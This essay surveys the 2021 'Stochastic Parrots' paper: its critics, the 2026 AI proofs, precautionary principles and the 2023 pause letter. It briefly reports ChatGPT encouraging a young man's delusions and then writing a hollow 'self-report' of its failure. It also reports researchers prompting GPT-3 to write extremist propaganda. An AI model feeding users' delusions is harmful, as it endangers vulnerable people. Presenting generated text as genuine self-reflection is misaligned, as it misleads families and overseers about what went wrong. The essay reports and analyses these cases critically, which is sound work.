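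The stitching part fits the program that rolled dice over the English Bible better than it fits GPT-3. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the definition describes a Markov chain, a process that picks each item by fixed probabilities given the current state, and that Transformers are nothing of the kind. Strictly speaking, any model with a limited context is a Markov chain if the whole context counts as the state. But it can't work from a record of the sequences it has seen. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of just five tokens is

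50,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^23

or about a trillion times the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but over a context of two thousand tokens almost every sensible text is new as well. The network has to have learned something more general than which words occurred together.

Another commenter under the essay reads the definition more charitably. Bender and colleagues traced the steps from counting programs to Transformers, so they clearly knew the difference. On this reading, they meant only that a model predicts likely text. That is true of a model straight after its main training run but less true after post-training, when developers reward whole answers for being helpful or correct.

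### Why readers supply the meaning

Much older evidence supports the claim about readers. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and adding a stock phrase. If a user typed "You hate me", ELIZA could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist, a part that requires almost no knowledge of the world. People became attached to it even though they knew it was a program.

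Readers still respond this way. *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes a mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it had become manic and delusional. ChatGPT answered at length that it had failed him by encouraging his delusions. EPIC objects that this was text in the style of an error analysis, with no reflection behind it. Even if a model had some insight into its own mistakes, the company would have been the right party to ask, because only it has the logs, can change the product and can be liable for it.

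The third step of the argument doesn't depend on a large model or a particular theory of meaning. ELIZA was a small program that by any account understood nothing, yet its users read meaning into its replies. Even a model that understood language perfectly could still produce text that nobody is accountable for.

### The harms, and which of them grow with size

Bender and colleagues expected generated text to spread the prejudices in its training data. Their examples range from the phrase "women doctors", which can imply that doctors are normally men, to calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", to slurs. A word filter can catch slurs but not the prejudiced use of an ordinary word like "tantrum". Readers who belong to the targeted group are hurt, while others find a prejudice confirmed and may act on it. People then post the text online, and developers collect it to train the next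 model. If the model is part of a classifier or a search engine, neither the user nor the person affected may ever notice the prejudice.

These harms do not require a model of a particular size, and measurements of the link between size and bias have given mixed results. Size matters mainly because a larger model's text is more convincing and reaches more people.

Fluent text is also useful to people who don't care whether it is true. Bender and colleagues mention services that write term papers and a GPT-3 bot that posted on Reddit, but their main example is extremism. They cite Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who got GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Every example McGuffie and Newhouse published came from their first or second attempt at a prompt. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts to make potential recruits think many people shared their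 views. This would harm the recruits and, more seriously, anyone they later attacked.

McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could produce extremist text cheaply, but not that a fake crowd recruits anybody. Model size plausibly mattered, because earlier models became incoherent within a few sentences, but Bender and colleagues cite no comparison of model sizes. The threat also doesn't depend on the text lacking meaning, since the propagandist supplies the intent and a model that understood its readers would serve the purpose better.

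The translation example comes from a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, which the software translated as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The man did mean something by his post, but readers who couldn't check the Arabic mistook the software's output for his meaning.

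The arrest came a year before BERT and three years before GPT-3, so very large language models didn't cause it. Bender and colleagues use it to argue that such models could make matters worse, because readers can tell from an awkward translation that something may be wrong, but not from a fluent one. But better models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose an old system makes 100 errors in some body of text and readers spot 60, so that 40 get through. If a more fluent system makes 30 errors and readers spot 5, only 25 get through. If it makes 50 and they spot 5, 45 get through, which is more than before. Which of these happens has to be measured, and the 2021 paper cites research only on the link between fluency and how accurate a translation seems.

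Extraction of personal data is the only harm for which the paper reports a measured effect of model size. A model with many parameters can fit its training text so closely that it reproduces parts of it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted personal information from models' training data by prompting them, and found this easier with larger models. Bender and colleagues reject the defence that such information was already public, because collecting it in a model gives people another way to find it. They add that users might ask a model for tax-avoidance advice, for example, knowing that the answer is unreliable, and use it as a clue for their own searches.

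| Harm | Evidence in the 2021 paper that size matters | Does it require a model without meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of stereotypes and abuse | None specific to this harm | No |
| Extremist or deceptive text | By argument: large models stay on topic for longer | No |
| Unnoticed translation errors | By argument: fluent passages hide mistakes | Partly, since understanding would prevent some errors |
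| Extraction of personal data | Measured: larger models are more susceptible | No |

A limit on parameters would therefore help most clearly with privacy. Developers could also protect privacy without limiting model size by removing personal details from the training text, but they would need to know what the text contained.

### Whether larger models were a wrong turning

Bender and colleagues found that about 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper. They also feared that chasing benchmark scores with ever larger models would bring the field no closer to language understanding, and would take time away from methods that try to capture meaning and from technology that works with small, carefully chosen datasets. More than 90% of the world's languages, used by over a billion people, had little or no language technology.

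In 2020 there was good evidence that high test scores could mislead. Bender and Koller describe a test in which BERT had to follow short arguments and did surprisingly well. When other researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on how many words the two shared, and it did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to make that shortcut fail.

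The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain in this way. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a proof that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found that its proof used a completely new construction.

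In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP dating from the late 1970s. The two proofs give different bounds, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The next day, OpenAI proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying large matrices takes time that grows as the matrix size to the power 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected proving the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

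BERT's shortcuts could not have produced these results, because nobody had a proof to copy and so there were no existing answers with telltale words. The results also don't depend on a generous reader supplying the meaning, because Lean checks every step mechanically. By 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had been retracted.

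On Bender and Koller's own definition, statements about abstract worlds also have meaning, and a system that can establish which of those statements are true has much of what people wanted from understanding. A defender of their argument could reply that a Lean proof is a string of symbols, and so the purest case of form. But if success of this kind counts as "mere form", the distinction between form and meaning no longer helps much in predicting what models will be able to do.

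Moshkovitz's other remarks help the defence more. She found the paper "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without help from AI. It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why known impossibility results didn't stand in the way. A correct proof could have these flaws if its writer had little sense of the reader. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model for a reasonable statement of one part, it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper.

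The complaint about opportunity cost also compared large language models with other methods, and nobody knows what the field would have achieved with those. The proofs show that the path through large language models was not a dead end, but they don't show that size alone was enough, since developers now add a great deal of post-training. They also do nothing for the languages that still lack technology, so that half of the complaint is unaffected.

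### The 2026 clarifications

Mitchell and Bender both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. In a March post headed "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", Mitchell wrote that the phrase applies to language models but not to the larger systems that companies build around them, which may search the web, run code or check their own work. As quoted in a comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she says that models "parrot" small spans of text, chosen because they are probable continuations, and are not designed to repeat text word for word. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating software as human.

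Mitchell's distinction was already in the 2021 paper, which defined a language model by its training on prediction. Under that definition, results that depend on tools and outside checks don't count against the phrase. But the phrase now covers very little of what people use, because the chatbots and agents of 2026 are all systems in Mitchell's sense.

Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* (2026), a sympathetic line-by-line reading, tries to show that the distinction still matters. A chatbot can look up whether a train has left, but the model receives the timetable as more text, so Salvaggio thinks the lookup changes little at the level of meaning. Salvaggio has more trouble with the claim that the output reflects no model of the reader's mind, since a whole industry adjusts these models to please an imagined reader. *On Flocks*, an essay on the same site, prefers "stochastic flocks" to the parrot image for agentic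 systems.

Bender replied in May that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis that results could refute. She is right about the part that describes training, because no proof, however impressive, changes the fact that GPT-3 learned by predicting text. But a description can still be inaccurate, and researchers can investigate whether "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning" accurately describe what goes on inside a model. Her 2020 argument also made predictions, and some of them failed.

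In her encyclopedia article, Bender suggests that when testers report that a model reasons, they may be reading reasoning into a system that models the distribution of word forms. This remains a serious possibility when a person judges the output by how it sounds, but it is a poor explanation when the output is a proof that a machine has checked.

Critics see a pattern in such replies. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains that people respond to each new success by saying nobody ever denied it was possible, and then name a harder test. The mathematician Thomas Kahle has quoted a 2026 paper's warning about a "god of the gaps" philosophy, in which human thought is whatever machines can't yet do. This criticism fits the claims about ability, but not the claim that nobody is accountable for a model's text, which has stayed the same since 2021.

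### The case that models represent meaning

The most direct evidence that a model can learn what text is about from its form comes from examining the model's internal activity. *Stochastic parrot*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the phrase, gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small Transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

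Othello is an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no amount of text determines everything about a coconut. A board position is also not a communicative intent, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the relation M. It is more relevant to C, conventional meaning, which Bender and Koller tie to whether a statement is true in some model of the world. A system that tracks the board has the information it needs to tell true statements about the position from false ones. That is enough to refute the claim that training on form can never lead to anything beyond form.

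In another example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. A program's meaning is the function it computes from inputs to outputs, and the model would never have seen an input paired with its output. Developers now routinely train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding the ones that work, which provides the kind of evidence that was missing. The 2020 argument may be sound for models trained on code alone, but it doesn't apply to models trained this way. Human ratings provide similar but weaker evidence for ordinary language, because they carry information about what readers wanted.

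Other replies compare models with people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google, argued in 2021 that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Bender and Katz (2026) answer that he can't show that language models have inner lives or relationships as people do, and that the comparison demeans Deafblind people. They found the same argument in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. Keller still had touch, and other people spelled words into her hand, so her example shows that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but not that text alone is enough.

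Sam Altman made the comparison more bluntly in 2022, tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everybody else. Bender replies that every period compares the brain to its newest machinery. Descartes compared it to hydraulics, Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano, and the comparison to a computer may be no better. This is a fair reason not to assume the likeness, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from Othello-GPT.

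### What survives if the claim about meaning is wrong

The claim that models work without any reference to meaning is now the weakest premise in the 2021 case. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges calls it either irrelevant or wrong in every detail, and thinks it has hurt AI ethics by giving people a technical excuse to ignore real problems. The writer asks for work on energy use, biased training data and the concentration of power in large laboratories, starting from an accurate account of what the systems can do.

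This is possible because those parts of the case do not rely on the octopus thought experiment. Training GPT-3 took the same electricity whether or not the model understood its training text. Hidden prejudice against a dialect does as much damage in a model that understands the dialect as in one that doesn't. An undocumented dataset is no easier to trace if the model represents meaning, and records may matter even more in that case, because people will trust the model with more decisions.

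The point about accountability also holds, in a narrower form. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats it as a claim about social standing: however well a model reasons, it can't take responsibility for an assertion as a person can. Society could change this by deciding who is responsible for what a model says, and a court can hold a company liable for its chatbot's text without deciding whether the chatbot meant it.

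## What developers were asked to do before building, and how precautionary that was

A developer who accepted everything in the 2021 paper about energy, data and meaning would still need to know how to run the next project differently. Bender and colleagues spread their advice on this over several sections and never number it. In working order, it comes to six steps:

1. Estimate what the model will cost in money, energy and emissions before choosing a line of research.
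2. Set a budget for documenting the training data, and collect only as much as it will cover.
3. Work out who will use the model and who else it will affect, and find out what those people value.
4. Imagine that the project has failed, and work back to the causes.
5. Look for other routes to the same goal, including ones that need less data and computation.
6. Decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks and, if they do, put some of the effort into reducing the harm.

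Doing all of this early matters more than the exact order. Bender and colleagues warn that researchers who are committed to an idea are less likely to change course when they learn of possible harms. Testing after training can still find a fault, but by then the developer has spent the money and electricity and has a strong reason to release the model.

### Stakeholders and imagined failures

The paper recommends value sensitive design for the third step. This is a set of methods that Batya Friedman, Bender's co-author on data statements, developed with colleagues. The approach distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected when others use it. When Facebook mistranslated the post, the police were direct stakeholders and the man they arrested was an indirect one. A developer who surveyed only people who read translations might have heard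 that the translations were clear and helpful. The methods include cards that prompt designers to think about long-term effects, short stories about a system in wide use, and panels of people with first-hand experience of the situation.

The fourth step, the pre-mortem, comes from business. Before a launch, team members assume that the product has failed and explain why. A team building translation software might start from a wrongful arrest. One member suggests that the software didn't warn that a translation might be wrong, another that nobody tested short greetings in dialect, and a third that the police never asked an Arabic speaker. Each cause has a different remedy, and the last doesn't involve the model. Bender and colleagues think the exercise would make developers consider a model's worst performance as well as its average score and a few hand-picked successes.

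Both methods are easiest to apply to a product with one purpose, which GPT-3 did not have. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, reported a workshop participant's point that nobody could anticipate all of GPT-3's behaviour because it accepts any text as input. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, likewise found it easier to reason about a specific system with specific users than about a model that others can adapt in unforeseen ways. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues that studying the people affected by likely uses still reveals risks, even if nobody can cover every use. That is reasonable, but the procedure will miss some harms, just as audits of finished models do.

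A bigger weakness is that the procedure has no pass mark. The sixth step leaves the decision to the developer, who usually gains by going ahead. A company could complete every step, file the results and train the model anyway. The paper gives no formula for the decision, but its logic amounts to choosing the larger of two models only if

(B_large − B_small) > (C_large − C_small)

where B stands for a model's benefits and C for its costs and harms. A large model can be very useful and still fail this test, if a smaller one would provide most of the same benefits. Suppose a model ten times the size raises the share of correctly captioned words from 94% to 95%. That one percentage point has to justify the entire extra cost. Much of the disagreement about precaution is over what to do when nobody can put a value on one of the four terms.

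### A change of default

In their conclusion, Bender and colleagues call on researchers to "carefully weigh these risks while pursuing this research direction", so they assume that the research will continue. They do not ask for a ban, a moratorium or a fixed limit on parameters. They make no demands of governments, and only ask whether some policy could effectively regulate the use of large models.

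Two other passages sound stricter. One discusses what would be lost if, "as we advocate, the field backs off from the path of ever larger LMs". The other, in the last paragraph, calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development".

Bender and colleagues want to change the field's default without forbidding anyone to build larger models. In their introduction, they hope for a "reallocation of efforts" towards approaches that avoid some of the risks and keep the benefits. In 2020, a laboratory that acquired more chips and more text would normally train a larger model unless something prevented it. Under the paper's advice, the laboratory would first need a reason to train one.

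Bender and colleagues think applications meant to pass convincingly for human carry a risk of "extreme harms", and in their 2021 paper they call work on them a "bright line". Lawyers use that term for a rule that leaves no room for judgement, such as a speed limit, but here it introduces a condition that developers need to understand and model the effects of such work to block foreseeable harm.

The paper sets three rules for developers. The mildest is to weigh the costs and report them, which takes effort but allows any conclusion. A stricter rule is to collect only as much data as the developer can document, though a larger budget raises that limit. The strictest is to understand the effects of imitating humans before building systems that do so. If nobody can predict the effects of a convincing artificial companion, this rule implies that nobody should release one yet, however much they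 are willing to spend.

The strictest rule has the least to do with model size. It would apply to a chatbot as simple as ELIZA, but not to an enormous model that only ranks search results. It is also the vaguest of the three, because the paper doesn't define how convincing an imitation has to be or how much understanding is enough.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it exists or how large it is. The 2021 paper never mentions the principle, but people often describe warnings about new technology in its terms, and it helps in judging how demanding the paper's recommendations were.

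Governments adopted one well-known version of the precautionary principle at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this version, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote another version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the proponent of an activity to bear the burden of proof, and the decision process to include the people who might be affected and an examination of the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

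The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that the Rio version makes the weaker claim. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much. For example, if nobody knows whether a new pesticide harms bees, a regulator may restrict it under Rio, while under Wingspread the manufacturer has to show that it is acceptable.

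The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin analysed such rules as making some kind of action mandatory when there is an uncertain threat. Their four parts are the threat, the uncertainty, the action and the command, meaning how binding the rule is. A rule is stronger if it covers lesser threats, requires less evidence, demands more drastic action or leaves less discretion. Later writers have kept this scheme, including Hausken (2018), whose *Formalizing the Precautionary Principle* expresses the four parts in set theory. The table applies the scheme to both wordings and to the three rules in the 2021 paper.

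| Rule | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | No full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Doubt is no excuse for delay |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures; proponent bears the burden of proof | Measures "should" follow |
| Weigh and report | Emissions, expense, bias, misuse | Varies from measured to speculative | Estimate, consult, compare, then decide | Urged on researchers |
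| Cap the data | Harm that nobody can trace to its source | Nobody knows what the data contain | Collect less | Proposed as the solution |
| Understand first | "Extreme harms" from imitating people | Effects not yet understood | Study the effects before going ahead | Stated as a need |

Weighing and reporting resemble the Wingspread process because they involve the people affected and consider alternatives. But they don't put the burden of proof on the developer, who may carry on if the evidence is inconclusive. The cap on data is stronger in one respect, because it applies once the documentation budget runs out, even if no one has found anything harmful in the text. Not knowing what the data contains is therefore a reason not to collect more. The rule on imitating humans comes closest to Wingspread, because the burden of explanation falls on whoever wants to build the system.

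All three have little binding force. The Rio Declaration is a declaration by governments, and versions of its precautionary principle have since entered treaties and national laws. The 2021 paper is advice from researchers to other researchers, with no penalty for ignoring it.

### Whether "precaution" is the right word

In 2004 Sandin also tried to define what makes an action precautionary, as distinct from preventive. On his account, people take a precaution against a harm if they intend to prevent it, are not sure it would happen otherwise, and have good reason to think that it might happen and that the action would help. Wearing a seat belt is a precaution against injury in a crash, whereas turning off the tap before a full bath overflows is prevention, because the bath would certainly overflow otherwise.

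By this test, much of the 2021 case is about prevention. Training a large model is certain to use a lot of electricity. Researchers had already recorded GPT-3 continuing harmless sentences with abuse, and police had arrested a man over a bad translation. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from Google's sister company DeepMind, drew a similar distinction by marking each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". It listed environmental harm from running models as observed, and damage to job quality and artists' livelihoods as anticipated. The version of the list reproduced in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, also marks stereotypes, hate speech and worse performance for some languages as observed.

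"Precaution" suits the 2021 paper's warning that language models could be used to fake crowds of extremists, because that warning was a forecast. It also suits part of the argument about bias, because a developer could know that existing models were biased without knowing whether one ten times larger would be worse.

Calling the whole case precautionary makes it sound weaker than it is, because researchers had already documented some of the harms. A developer can respond to a merely possible harm by saying there isn't enough evidence yet. That response doesn't work for a documented harm, so the developer has to offer a remedy or point to a greater benefit.

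Undocumented data are an unusual case because the developers themselves create much of the uncertainty. They can find out where their text came from by keeping records as they collect it, whereas learning what a new chemical does to human health may take decades of research.

### Goldberg on size and politics

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, made the most useful early criticism. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) agreed with most of *Stochastic Parrots* and told people to read it, but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. Small models can also learn from bad text, repeat prejudice, be hard to interpret and waste energy, while Switch, the largest model in the paper's table, was comparatively efficient. Goldberg feared that readers would conclude that small models were safe, and that the press and the public had already begun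 to treat size as the danger.

Gebru replied on social media that the authors counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg answered that this didn't help, because the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't necessarily diverse or high-quality. If someone did manage to collect a huge amount of good text, the argument gives no reason to think it would be worse than a small amount.

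Later evidence on energy and bias mostly supports Goldberg's point about parameters. But he went too far in writing that none of the paper's criticisms concerned model size, since the paper reports that personal data are easier to extract from larger models. A reader who signed as Mark commented under Goldberg's post that running a very large model takes several expensive chips, so fewer people can study its faults.

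The dispute over data is easier to settle because Bender and colleagues later stated their answer. In slides for a September 2021 talk, they asked "How big is too big?" and pointed to the documentation budget. On that reading, a dataset is too big when its makers can no longer say what is in it. The limit applies to undocumented data, so Goldberg's huge collection of good text would be acceptable if its makers had kept track of its contents.

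Goldberg also complained that the paper takes a political position without admitting it. He read the section on harms as a demand that models reflect the world as the authors would like it to be, without slurs or phrases such as "woman doctors". He thought it at least as legitimate for a model to reflect the text it learned from. An abuse filter has to recognise slurs, a historian may want a model that keeps the prejudices of a period, and a model that writes fiction may need to write characters who swear. Developers can often keep such language out of a product that should avoid it by using other parts of the software.

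Goldberg's examples are good, but the paper doesn't propose the purge he describes. Bender and colleagues criticise filters that delete pages for containing listed words, partly because they also remove text in which people reclaim slurs. Most of the passages he objected to describe what may happen if someone releases a biased model's text to the public. A day after posting, Goldberg acknowledged that one could read the section as advice, in which case most of the disagreement would disappear.

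A commenter called MadamePratolungo pressed Goldberg on the difference between text and the world. Most of the world's roughly two billion Muslims have nothing to do with terrorism, but GPT-3 often associated Muslims with terrorism because its training text did. Goldberg replied that he meant only that a model of Reddit should reflect Reddit, and he conceded that existing models probably do not reproduce even their own data accurately. They tend to exaggerate what is common and neglect what is rare. Good records would help both sides, because the historian also needs to know which texts the model learned from.

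Another comment, from October 2021, turns the argument about minorities against small datasets. Researchers on fairness often use a German credit dataset with 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, which has around 83 million people, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain on average

1,000 × 60,000 ÷ 83,000,000 ≈ 0.7

A sample with so few Sorbs can't show how banks treat them. The people choosing the sample can correct for this by deliberately including more people from small groups, but only if they think of those groups.

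### Lissack on unstated assumptions

Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science at Tongji University in Shanghai, was much more hostile. *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (Lissack, 2021) was based on a draft circulating in December 2020. Lissack thought the draft's questions about harm were a public service and agreed that people might mistake GPT-3's paragraphs for coherent thought, but objected that the draft presented advocacy as research, left its assumptions unstated, and considered drawbacks but not benefits.

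Lissack lists twelve such assumptions. One is a standard of fairness derived from the philosopher John Rawls, under which an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off. Others are that nothing can offset environmental harm and that some people are wise enough to choose the training text for everyone else. The conclusions follow from all twelve together, so readers who accept only some of them will want to see the trade-offs.

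The point about fairness is partly right. Bender and colleagues want the benefits of research to be "at least evenly distributed" or to go mainly to the most marginalised people, and they do not defend this against other views of justice. But they use it to guide how researchers spend their time, which is much milder than condemning anything that fails to help the worst-off. They also accept that a model may take a lot of energy to train if it takes little to run, which would make no sense if they considered all environmental harm unacceptable.

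Lissack was right that the paper takes a position, and that nobody can judge a trade-off from a list of drawbacks. The published version tells researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks. But it never estimates the benefits of an actual large model, so readers cannot see how the authors would carry out their sixth step.

Lissack warns that choosing training text could lead to censorship, and cites Galileo. A model trained on approved text might be used to police what scientists say, and it would cope badly with anything its curators hadn't expected. The word filter for C4 showed that the danger is real, but it was a crude automatic filter of the kind Bender and colleagues oppose. Large web datasets weren't free of selection either, since links posted by Reddit users had already shaped the data for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some selection is unavoidable, and documentation at least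 lets outsiders see how it was done.

### Captions for Deaf users

If developers stopped making models larger, some people would lose benefits they might otherwise have had. Bender and colleagues discuss this using speech recognition, which has improved partly because of larger language models. Better speech recognition means better automatic captions, which give Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, one of the groups Bender and colleagues want to protect, access to sound they would otherwise miss.

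The paper's main answer is that a large language model may be one way to help, but not the only one. In 2021 the largest models were too slow to caption live speech, so researchers were already looking for other methods. Most of the world's languages also lack the terabytes of text that a very large model needs, so good captions in those languages require a different approach. The paper adds in a note that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones, and that some Deaf communities prefer human captions together with sign-language interpretation.

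If large models did prove essential, Bender and colleagues would treat them as a dual-use technology, one that serves both good and harmful purposes, rather than call for a ban. Developers could keep using them for speech recognition and limit the harm from generated text, for example by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect.

OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, supports one half of their argument and counts against the other. It was much better than earlier systems in many languages with only about 1.6 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as GPT-3, so better captions did not need an enormous model. But OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, far more than anyone could document by listening, and a strict cap on data might have prevented that training.

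Speech recognition was also a convenient example, since the largest models were of little use for it. The reply is less convincing where size did help, as with GShard's translations from neglected languages. Critics say strong forms of the precautionary principle are paralysing in such cases. If both building a translation system and withholding it may harm Yoruba speakers, a rule against risking harm forbids both. Weighing harms against benefits avoids this problem because it also counts the harm of doing nothing.

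### A more radical position

In October 2020, the month the authors submitted their paper, the sociologists Alex Hanna, who worked at Google Research, and Tina Park, an independent researcher, went further in *Against Scale* (Hanna and Park, 2020). Their essay criticised "scale thinking", the belief in Silicon Valley that a good product is one that can grow without changing its basic design. The essay isn't about language models, and "scale" in it doesn't refer to the size of a model.

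They argue that this kind of growth requires interchangeable users, because a company that wants to serve a billion people with one product has to assume they all need roughly the same thing. It fails those who don't. They cite the owner of a Black hair salon in a mostly white college town, who found that the review site Yelp made her business almost invisible. She had to work hard to get listed, and her customers were reluctant to check in through the app because they already felt watched.

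Hanna and Park's alternative is mutual aid, in which people organise to meet one another's needs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, volunteers with Bed-Stuy Strong, a network in Brooklyn, wrote software to support relationships between neighbours and chose not to design it for rapid growth. A person could donate one week and receive food the next. Hanna and Park end with questions to ask about any system, such as whether it centralises power and whether it treats people's contributions as interchangeable.

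A large model could pass Bender and colleagues' test if its benefits were great enough and its data well documented. Hanna and Park would still be suspicious of it, because they object to one model serving everyone. Their essay is more helpful for organising a neighbourhood than for deciding whether to build a captioning system for millions of strangers, since a network of volunteers could hardly replace such a system.

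### The same harms, with continued scaling

Most researchers who wrote about these risks in 2021 drew a different conclusion. The workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised took place on 14 October 2020, a week after the deadline for the parrots paper. Participants came from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. They discussed bias, disinformation and lost jobs, and some doubted that a company like OpenAI had the standing to decide which biases were acceptable for society. But several expected models to keep improving as they grew well beyond GPT-3's size, and one compared the steadiness of the trend to a law of physics.

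Participants estimated that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its work, and concluded that the leaders should use that time to set norms for everyone else. The estimate also supports a serious objection to restraint. If a laboratory decides not to build a model and a rival builds it nine months later, the harm is only delayed, and the rival is in control. Bender and colleagues noticed that institutions seemed to be competing over size. They addressed the whole field, which would solve the problem if everyone listened, but suggested no way to keep one laboratory from going ahead alone.

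Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred people at Stanford, published their much longer report in August 2021. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and they worried that every product built on one would inherit its defects. They called reducing this risk the central challenge in developing these models further. They also separated research from deployment, proposing warning labels for research models that were unfit for release and much stricter testing for models that affect people's lives. This puts the main check after training, when the developer has already caused the emissions and chosen the data.

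Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind grouped 21 risks into six areas and cited the 2021 paper several times. Abeba Birhane, whose work on image datasets Bender and colleagues had relied on, was a co-author of the DeepMind report. Weidinger and colleagues accept that developers carry much of the responsibility, and say that a model is not safe to deploy if developers have not sufficiently reduced its harmful language. But they say that every risk they list has "feasible paths to mitigation". The report leaves out most of the risks that come from training and does not compare harms with benefits, so it was not enough to decide whether to build the next model.

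These groups disagreed mainly about how much developers could repair a model after training it. If developers can remove most of the harm later, it makes sense to build first and concentrate on testing. Fine-tuning has since reduced open abuse considerably, which supports DeepMind's view, but it has barely reduced hidden prejudice against dialects. It also cannot recover the energy used in training or replace records that nobody kept.

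### What developers did next

DeepMind published its list of risks in December 2021 alongside Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, over a hundred billion more than GPT-3. Other companies were also building large models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022) cites two Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan (about 260 billion parameters) and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 (about 245 billion), as well as Google's LaMDA (137 billion).

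Growth in parameter counts then slowed for a reason unrelated to the 2021 paper. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the larger Gopher with the same training computation because it learned from more than four times as much text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They responded by collecting more text, which Bender and colleagues had wanted to limit.

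Their list of harms had more influence than their rules. *The AI risk repository* started from DeepMind's taxonomy because the taxonomy and related papers were among the most cited in the field, and its categories recurred in other lists. Developers also began routinely publishing reports on their models' risks, but usually at release, after making the decisions that the 2021 paper recommended thinking through beforehand.

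Developers did not adopt the rule about imitating humans. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which converses in fluent first-person prose, as a free "research preview" and said it wanted users' feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Bender and colleagues had wanted developers to understand such a system's effects first.

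## The calls to pause frontier training and how the 2021 authors answered them

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated 22 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release and about a week after GPT-4's. Its signers feared losing control of machines that might soon become more intelligent than people, a danger Bender and colleagues had never written about. But the letter cited their 2021 paper, and within days the paper's four named authors replied that the institute was worried about the wrong danger.

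### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly.

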